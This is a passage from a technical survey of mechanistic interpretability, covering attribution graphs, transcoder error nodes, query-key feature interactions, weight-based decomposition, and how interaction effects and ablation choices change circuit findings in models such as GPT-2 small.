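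A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, and researchers usually sort them by hand into groups with a similar role. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 4B with per-layer transcoders, relies on human experts for the final circuit. Open tools now compute and display the graphs, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automate the grouping. The second paper uses a language model and tests it on 15 reference graphs from a single model. Its grouping ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position, so two features with similar descriptions could end up in one group even if they lie on different routes.

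### What a 50% match says about the edges

The edges describe a replacement for the model, so their value depends on how well the replacement imitates the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of test cases. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

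In half of the cases, the features alone lead to a different answer from the model's, so the edges between them can't fully explain its choice. Matching answers don't prove that the edges are correct either, because a different mechanism can produce the same token.

To build an attribution graph, the researchers therefore correct the replacement on the prompt under study. They fix the attention weights and divisors at their original values and add a constant for the part of each MLP output that the features miss. The corrected version matches the model's output exactly, but only because it includes what the features missed. For instance, if the features reconstruct 7 of an MLP output of 10, an error node supplies the other 3. The error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it ends there.

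In one published graph, for a prompt taken from a patent, 61% of the influence on the output came from routes that began at the tokens. With per-layer transcoders, the share was 37%, and the rest began at error nodes. The share can be much lower on unusual text. When Haiku refused a malware request that was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at those letters were error nodes, so the graph could not show what in the request triggered the refusal.

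### Checking the edges by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the edges were right by suppressing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on the second feature of removing the first.

Some of this agreement is built in. If the attention weights are fixed, suppressing a feature removes the vector it writes to the stream, so any feature that reads that direction must respond much as its edge predicts. The researchers say this result is guaranteed for certain choices of layer. The test is informative about effects further along a route, where the replacement could be wrong. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also lower C.

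One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions. Long paths in an attribution graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, even if every edge looks plausible.

Targeted tests can still support a particular mechanism. In the addition example, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but it did not predict the exact answer.

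The interventions were also too coarse to check individual edges. The researchers often suppressed whole groups of features, set them to negative values rather than zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

### Why a head looked where it did

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why a head attended to that token. The usual explanation is induction, which an older method, path patching, can find by patching into a head's queries and keys. On this prompt, the attribution graph therefore explains less than path patching does.

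The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features at option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Intervention tests don't reveal this gap, because they also hold the attention weights fixed.

The match between a query and a key can be split by feature on both sides. If f is a feature at the current position i, and g a feature at an earlier position j, their joint contribution to the attention score before the softmax is

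z(f) · z(g) · [w(f) Q] · [w(g) K] / √d

Here Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of its queries and keys. In the example, f could represent the current token "Aunt", and g the fact that the token before "Sally" was "Aunt". UNPACK holds the query fixed and divides the keys among senders, so it shows that g matters but not that it matters because of f. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by such interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs.

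The number of pairs grows quickly. If 88 features are active at each position, the average for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model, one head has 88² = 7,744 pairs to score for every pair of positions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes the result easier to read by first splitting each side into its mean and whatever is specific to the token. This gives four terms:

| | Mean key | Specific key |
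|---|---|---|
| **Mean query** | A constant | Tokens the head favours whatever the query is |
| **Specific query** | A shift that depends only on the query | Particular pairs of query and key tokens |

If the mean key is the same at every position, each term in the first column adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the attention weights. That leaves only the second column to explain, where the pairs of features matter mainly in the lower cell.

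Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a small number of shared subspaces instead of listing pairs of features (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*). An attention head gives a high score when a feature in the query and a feature in the key align within one of these subspaces. Lee and colleagues first tested the method in a simplified setting, then found interpretable subspaces in large language models.

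All of these splits apply to one head at a time, but several heads may perform one function together. Anthropic researchers describe multitoken transcoders in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. These transcoders give each feature its own weighted combination of the attention patterns of a layer's heads, so a single feature can represent something that several heads do together.

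### Weights between features that never act together

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. The factor w(s) · r(t) is fixed across prompts, so it should allow a map that covers all of them. However, the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so almost every pair of features overlaps a little and has a small weight by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental weights interference. When they listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

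An accidental weight is harmless if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. A significant share of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active on the same token, though some of these pairs might be active together in rarer text.

Their solution is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

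adjusted weight = [w(s) · r(t)] · E[z(s) z(t)] / E[z(t)]

E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is. Suppose t has an activation of 1 on a tenth of all tokens and is otherwise inactive:

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation when t is active | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related feature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
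| Unrelated feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature that always switches t off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment removes the accidental weight in the second row, but it also removes the real one in the third, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active together with it. Attribution graphs have the same problem because they normally show only active features. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model answered a question, someone would have to know that the suppressed features exist and add them to the graph.

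For the game feature, the adjusted list was much easier to interpret, but some of its strongest entries had tiny virtual weights and ranked high almost entirely because the features often occurred together. Limiting the map to one subject avoids this problem. Among features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the unadjusted weights made sense, connecting addends to lookup features and lookup features to sums.

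### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder has its own weights, which may not correspond to anything in the original model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the model's own weight matrices. Their target was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 attention and MLP matrices as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

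x W ≈ Σₖ (x · vₖ) uₖ

Each piece reads one direction, vₖ, and writes along another, uₖ. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but here there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and training chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

During training, a separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Turning down the unimportant pieces, in any combination and by any amount, should not change the output. The method, called VPD, tests this with random combinations and with adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible. A penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

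The condition "in any combination" matters when pieces cancel. If one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a weaker test that only removed them together would discard both. VPD has to count both as important because removing either one alone changes the logit.

The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 of which were important at an average token. Unlike the number of features in a transcoder, the number of pieces in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed eight times as many. This suggests that VPD does not keep dividing general mechanisms into narrower ones.

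To connect the pieces on a given prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues use a gradient:

strength(s → t) = (∂a(t)/∂a(s))* · a(s) · g(s)

Here a(s) is the input's component along the direction that piece s reads, and g(s) is its importance. The asterisk means the gradient is blocked from flowing through any other piece. In the earlier model with logit = 2a + b and b = −2a, the ordinary derivative of the logit with respect to a is 0, because the direct effect of 2 and the effect of −2 through b cancel. Blocking the gradient through b leaves only the direct effect, 2.

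The query and key matrices are divided in the same way, so the graphs can include the causes of attention. The interaction strength between a query piece and a key piece also depends on the distance between the tokens. In layer 1, one pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only parts of this mechanism.

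The researchers then built two graphs for the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They pruned one graph so that it would withstand adversarial changes to the pieces outside it. They pruned the other so that it only had to give the right answer when the pieces outside it were turned off.

| How they pruned the graph | Pieces | "her" with the other pieces off | "her" with the others scaled at random | "her" with the others scaled adversarially |
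|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial tests | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two clear routes: one carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. Both routes also appear in the larger graph, and removing the attention piece at the end of the first route from the full model changed its prediction to "his". The small graph is therefore part of the mechanism, but it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does and leaves out nearly all the pieces that keep the model from predicting other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most work that finds a circuit by switching off everything else. It is still unclear how much resistance to adversarial changes a correct circuit should have, because an optimiser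 can also exploit combinations that no one would otherwise test.

The paper's own decomposition is not very robust by this standard. Twenty steps of adversarial optimisation changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and 160 steps changed them by 25. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the model's loss after 12% of its training. VPD replaced MLP layers better than transcoders did for a given number of active units when each method used its standard training, but not when both had the same training objectives.

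The connections are also less exact than those between transcoder features, which are exactly linear, although they belong to a replacement model. VPD's gradients pass through the original model's activation functions and softmax, so they can have the errors described earlier for gradient estimates. For example, if a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero, and the estimated connection strength may be far too low for a piece that the head depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues have so far applied the method to this one small model and traced only a few of its behaviours.

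## When do components have joint effects that do not add up?

Removing components one at a time predicts what happens when several are missing only if their effects add up. To check this for two components, A and B, an experimenter runs the model four times: with nothing ablated, without A, without B, and without both. Let Y be the output, with the ablated components in brackets. Then

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(none)

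is the loss from removing both minus the two separate losses. It equals the interaction effect defined earlier with the sign reversed, because it counts losses rather than changes. It is also the amount by which A's effect grows once B is gone.

| Case | Nothing ablated | Without A | Without B | Without both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1 |
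| The output needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 |
| A adds 2, and B reads A and subtracts half of it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = +1 |

The first row is the earlier example of two components that can each produce the output alone. When the output requires both components, removing either one eliminates it, so adding the two losses counts the same damage twice. In the last row, xINT is +1, as it is for two components that can replace each other, even though B cannot replace A. Instead, B reduces A's contribution from 2 to 1.

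### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads are the standard example of the first row. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and could otherwise have explained the compensation.

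In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three Name Movers of the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

The backup heads and the two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, both help keep the first loss small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after this ablation to the negative heads. Without the Name Movers, the backup heads attend more to the names and copy the name, while the negative heads attend less and suppress it less. Both responses reduce the loss, but only the backup heads replace the Name Movers' copying. The negative heads behave more like B in the last row of the table.

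Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the phenomenon on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families had some self-repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating them.

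Perhaps 30% of this self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the remaining 9.5 grows by 2% when the head is removed. The new logit is 9.5 · 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output changed. Two heads in the last layer can therefore have an interaction effect even though neither can read the other's output and neither is a backup.

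### The interaction inside a single patch

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that patching only one component does not avoid the problem. The component still interacts with the rest of the model, and noising includes that interaction in the component's score.

Their proof again uses four runs, which combine two values of the component with two values of everything else:

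| | Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Rest of the model on the counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Component has its clean value** | Y(clean) | Y(denoised) |
| **Component has its counterfactual value** | Y(noised) | Y(counterfactual) |

Noising compares the two runs in the left column, and denoising compares the two in the right column:

noising score = Y(clean) − Y(noised)
denoising score = Y(denoised) − Y(counterfactual)
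INT = noising score − denoising score

The noising score is therefore the denoising score plus INT. These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a field of statistics in which the noising score is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising score the pure indirect effect. "Pure" means that only the component under study carries clean information. The component's effect is still measured while the model processes a particular counterfactual prompt, so a different counterfactual could give a different score.

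INT and xINT have opposite signs for the same relationship. Suppose the component and the rest of the model are each enough to produce the output. The clean, noised and denoised outputs are all 1, and the counterfactual output is 0, so

INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

but xINT for the same redundancy is +1. INT is the extra effect a component has when everything else is clean, while xINT is the extra effect it has when something else is missing. If the output needs both, INT is +1 and xINT is −1.

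Redundancy can therefore make denoising and ablation give opposite results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that if each of several components is enough on its own to flip a model's decision, patching in any one of them will flip it, but removing any one may change nothing. The two interventions also differ without redundancy. Suppose a component contributes 5 to the output on one prompt and 4 on another. Patching the first value into the second run raises the output by 1, while setting the component to zero in that run lowers it by 4.

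### Why the residual stream produces it

The residual stream carries information around every component. Whatever an experimenter patches, the rest of the stream reaches the later layers from the other prompt, and those layers read the sum. If they respond nonlinearly to that sum, the effect of the patch can depend on what the rest of the stream contains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this as

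INT = δ(M)ᵀ H̄ δ(B)

where δ(M) is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ(B) is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over all combinations of the two changes. For example, suppose the output is the product of two stream entries, both 0 on the counterfactual prompt. On the clean prompt, the component sets one entry to 2 and the bypass sets the other to 3. The second derivative that links the two entries is 1, so INT = 2 · 1 · 3 = 6. This is the whole output, because either entry alone produces 0.

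The second-order correction to attribution patching also uses second derivatives, but it multiplies them by the component's own change on both sides, so it corrects the estimate for one patch without measuring how the result depends on the rest of the model.

INT is zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the later layers add the effects of the two changes. Later layers often add effects this way in transformers that a compiler builds from a program, because the compiler gives each variable its own part of the stream. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and prompt pair. Good results on compiled models, which Conmy and colleagues also used to test ACDC, therefore provide little evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained models.

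The formula also predicts that INT will be small when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching to compute noising and denoising scores for all attention heads, then ranked the heads by each score. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
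| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the larger GPT-2 models, someone who knew a head's rank by noising could say almost nothing about its rank by denoising.

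### Which heads each ranking misses

The IOI circuit can show which kinds of head cause the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues identified its heads' roles partly by removing whole groups. The next table gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' scores, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role | Denoising score (rank) | INT | Noising score (rank) |
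|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
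| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising understates the importance of the heads that copy the name. Head 9.9 has the highest denoising score, but removing it from an intact model reduces performance only slightly. Head 9.6 even appears harmful, although it copies the right answer. Ranking heads by absolute noising score would keep 9.6 in the circuit, ninth among the known circuit heads, but with the wrong sign. It would still miss a backup head like 9.0, whose noising score is close to zero. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

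Denoising misses most of the heads that direct the Name Movers' attention. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are among the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, is by denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the counterfactual prompt repeats no name, so these heads' output has nothing to act on. That prompt also contains neither of the two names whose logits the score compares, so the Name Movers could not copy the right answer from any position a patched head directed them to.

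Choosing a counterfactual that makes the two rankings agree doesn't solve this. When the names swap places, noising also leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26, because both prompts contain a repeated name. The large INT values with unrelated names make these heads visible.

INT shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not on which part. It is positive both for Induction heads, which help the model, and for Negative Name Movers, which work against the right answer. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score was larger than the average.

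### Pairs of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured xINT between each of the four S-Inhibition heads and each of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. All 36 values were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits a chain in which the S-Inhibition heads use the output of the earlier heads, so removing a head at one end reduces what a head at the other end contributes.

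Pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover all had positive values. Removing negative head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but only by 0.62 if S-Inhibition head 8.6 has already been removed. Head 8.6 helps direct attention to the right name, and the negative head can lower the logit difference more when it also attends to that name, so the two heads are not substitutes.

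The results for the backup heads are less tidy. A backup should matter more once the three Name Movers are gone:

| Backup head | Noising score with the Name Movers | Change once the Name Movers are gone (xINT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
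| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 behave like Name Movers and have negative INT, which suggests redundancy. But they change little when the Name Movers are removed, so their negative INT must come from elsewhere in the model. Head 11.2 has almost no INT, yet it changes the most after the removal, from hurting the task to helping it. Its single-head scores could not have predicted this change.

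When the Name Movers are removed, the noising score of Negative Name Mover 10.7 rises by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, which is more than the combined rise of 1.06 for the eight backup heads. This is consistent with the claim in *Copy Suppression* that much of the apparent backup comes from weaker suppression.

### When removing more does less damage

The same calculation works for whole groups of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave the 26 circuit heads their counterfactual values, then the other 118 heads, then all 144:

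| Heads with counterfactual values | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head lowers the logit difference less than removing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The losses from removing the circuit alone and the other heads alone add up to 6.19. This is about 2.5 more than the loss from removing them together, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. When the circuit is in place, the other heads improve the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them too recovers about 1.1 of the logit difference.

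The fall of 1.44 is also the usual measure of the circuit's faithfulness. It describes the effect of the other heads while the circuit works, which has the opposite sign to their effect on their own.

### Early MLP layers in the greater-than task

MLP layers interact too. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the early MLP layers of their greater-than circuit as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. They did not remove layers together.

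Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this on 1,000 prompt pairs. They replaced a layer's output with its mean over prompts whose starting year ends in 01, then measured the average logit of the correct years minus the average logit of the incorrect years.

| Pair | xINT |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
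| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

A chain should give negative values, and every pair with MLP 0 does, but MLP 2 gives positive values when paired with MLP 1 or MLP 3. Removing MLP 1 alone has an effect of 0.374 and removing MLP 2 alone has an effect of 0.517, but removing both has an effect of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates when the other is removed, and the same is true of MLPs 2 and 3. The signs for all six pairs stayed the same when the replacement values came from each prompt's own counterfactual.

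Each xINT is a net figure. One layer can feed another and also partly replace it, and these two effects push the value in opposite directions. The small value for MLPs 1 and 3 could mean that both effects are small or that they nearly cancel.

### Attention heads and MLP layers together

A head and the MLP layer in the same block are an obvious pair to test, because the MLP reads what the head has just written. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studies what happens when an experimenter edits the weights of both, so that they can no longer write along certain directions. One could predict the result by assuming that every component keeps its ordinary output apart from the deleted part. The prediction fails if deleting part of the head's output changes what the MLP computes. The size of the error in the block's output is at most

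D · ‖η‖ + Λ · ‖η‖²

where η is the vector that the edit removes from the head's output. D measures how strongly the normalisation and MLP respond to a small change in the stream, and Λ limits how fast that response itself can change. This error isn't the same as xINT. It counts the head's effect through the MLP as part of the interaction, whereas xINT already includes that effect in the loss from removing the head alone.

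Khemais derives a value of Λ from the weights and a few activation sizes. In 1,200 numerical checks on small transformers, the curvature never exceeded Λ, but the largest curvature measured was 650 to 2,400 times smaller than Λ. The formula therefore guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't usefully estimate its size. For components in different layers, Khemais gives an exact expression for the interaction, but no bound. The form of that expression suggests that no simple rule predicts the interaction's sign.

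A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, looked for IOI circuits with five different pairs of names. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. For each of these, Khemais set one head and one MLP layer to zero, separately and together, and divided the absolute interaction by the sum of the absolute separate effects:

| Names | Head's layer | MLP layer | Relative interaction |
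|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Tom | 19 | 22 | 0.066 |
| Mary and John | 25 | 22 or 23 | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 25 | 22 or 23 | 0.327 |

None of these pairs shares a block, so the test doesn't check the bound. It does show that an interaction effect needs no connection from the head to the MLP, because in two of the three cases the MLP comes first and cannot read anything the head writes. In those cases, the MLP might feed the head, directly or through a component in between, or neither might read the other and both might write to the input of a later component that responds nonlinearly. The final normalisation alone could produce a small interaction. Path patching from the MLP to the head would test whether there is a direct connection.

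Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, tested larger groups in six language models trained further on medical material. In each model they had found a few dozen MLP neurons that supported the right answer to medical exam questions. They ablated these neurons, a set of attention heads, and then both together. "Synergy", the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is another name for xINT.

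| Model | Heads alone | Neurons alone | Sum | Both | Synergy | Synergy divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 5.557 | 2.071 | 7.628 | 5.822 | −1.806 | −0.237 |
| BioMed-L3 | 2.871 | 0.949 | 3.820 | 3.459 | −0.360 | −0.094 |
| AlphaMed-7B | −0.216 | 1.829 | 1.613 | 1.385 | −0.228 | −0.141 |
| Meditron | −0.234 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.159 | −0.007 | −0.042 |

The ratio in the last column becomes unstable when the sum is close to zero. A fifth model, AFM-OpenMed, had the highest ratio, 0.678, because its synergy of 0.122 was divided by a sum of only 0.180. Its synergy was about one-fifteenth of AlphaMed-8B's. In Meditron, the sum is small because the separate effects have opposite signs. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, as Khemais does, would prevent this cancellation, but the ratio would still be unstable when both effects are tiny.

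Shreyas and colleagues measured each model only once, so they interpret only the large value for AlphaMed-8B. They call it redundancy between heads and neurons because the two effects overlap. But if heads and neurons could replace each other, removing both would do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and here it did less. The result is more consistent with one depending on the other, for example if the neurons need information that the heads supply.

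### More than two components

Testing components in pairs can miss some joint effects. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one of three components is present. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every individual effect and every pairwise xINT is 0. Removing all three lowers the output to 0, and this drop is a three-way term that no test of pairs can detect.

In general, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the loss from removing a set of components is the sum of their separate noising scores plus one xINT term for every subset of two or more. A set of n components has

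2ⁿ − n − 1

such subsets. This comes to 4 for three components, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all pairs of the 144 heads is feasible, since there are 10,296, and there are 487,344 triples. But each further order needs many more runs, and nothing guarantees that the higher terms are small.

The higher terms are also harder to interpret. For three components, the three-way term is

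Y(A, B) + Y(A, C) + Y(B, C) − Y(A) − Y(B) − Y(C) − Y(A, B, C) + Y(none)

The three-way interaction is 3 − 3 − 0 + 1 = +1 if any one component is enough to produce the output, and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 if the output needs all three. Its sign therefore doesn't distinguish these two cases, although the sign of a pairwise interaction does.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports three-way ablations of features in a model of cell biology. For triplets from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was on average 59% of the sum of the three separate effects, compared with 74% for pairs. Across eight triplets and 5,000 affected features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. These figures don't support the study's conclusions that the model is highly redundant and has no gates that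 need several features at once. A gate that needs all three features would lose its whole output if any one were ablated, so the joint effect would be a third of the sum. If the features could replace one another, the joint effect would be larger than the sum, which almost never happened.

Instead of counting the terms, Gong and colleagues ask the narrower question of which components become important once a particular group is removed. For each candidate head, they measure the effect of removing it with the group present and again with the group already removed. The difference between the two effects is the sum of all interaction terms that link the candidate to the group. When the group is the three Name Movers, there are seven such terms for each candidate. Two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, give the total of these terms but not their individual values.

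Their score measures how much the size of the effect grows, over the whole vocabulary. No score taken from one head in the intact model can replace this comparison, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues tested how often their score ranked one of the eight documented backup heads above another head. It did so 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 77% for the best score taken only after removing the Name Movers. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just how badly the model is disrupted.

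The size of an effect doesn't show its direction. Backup head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, so the size of its effect shrinks even though the head has switched to doing the Name Movers' job. A score based on the whole vocabulary may still grow, but a researcher would need the signed effects to tell whether a head has begun to help.

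## How far do the results depend on the way they are measured?

Because components interact, the measured strength of a connection depends on the state of the rest of the model during the test. The experimenter sets that state by choosing the prompts and the replacement value. The experimenter also decides which token positions to combine, what counts as a unit, how to score the output and how strong a connection must be to be kept. Changing some of these choices can reverse a conclusion.

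### Replacement values

When an experimenter cuts a connection, the receiver still needs a value in its place, and any replacement can give it an input that it never gets in ordinary use. Suppose two heads each write +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − b) from their outputs a and b. The heads always agree, so the neuron never fires on real text. Replacing b on a singular prompt can change that:

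| Replacement for b | Value | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over equally many singular and plural prompts | 0 | 1 |
| Value from a plural prompt | −1 | 2 |
| Value from another singular prompt | 1 | 0 |

The head produces −1 on plural prompts, but never while the other head produces 1. Once the neuron fires, it affects everything that reads from it, and the experimenter counts this as an effect of the connection. Replacing a component's output with zero also removes whatever the component supplies on every prompt, such as the bias-like output of layer-0 components, whereas a value from another prompt keeps that constant part.

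Normalisation spreads a change in some entries of the residual stream to the others. For example, suppose one component contributed (2, 0, 0, −2) to a residual stream of (3, 1, −1, −3). The mean is 0 and LayerNorm divides each entry by the standard deviation, √5 ≈ 2.24, so the next component receives 0.45 as the second entry. Without the contribution, the stream is (1, 1, −1, −1), the standard deviation is 1, and the second entry stays at 1 after LayerNorm. It has more than doubled, although the removed component added nothing to it. The same rescaling accounted for part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. Holding the divisor at its original value, as attribution graphs do, prevents the spread, but then the test no longer measures how the real model would respond.

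Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the replacement value matters when a researcher has to choose between circuits. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks and exchanged anything from a single connection to 75% of them for others, which gave many circuits of equal size. (For one task, the units were whole heads.) They scored each circuit in two ways:

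- Faithfulness is how close its output distribution is to the full model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence.
- Behaviour is how often it gives the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with replacement values from other prompts. For greater-than, it is how often the circuit gives a correct year.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour gets the better faithfulness score. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement used to measure faithfulness.

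| Task | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
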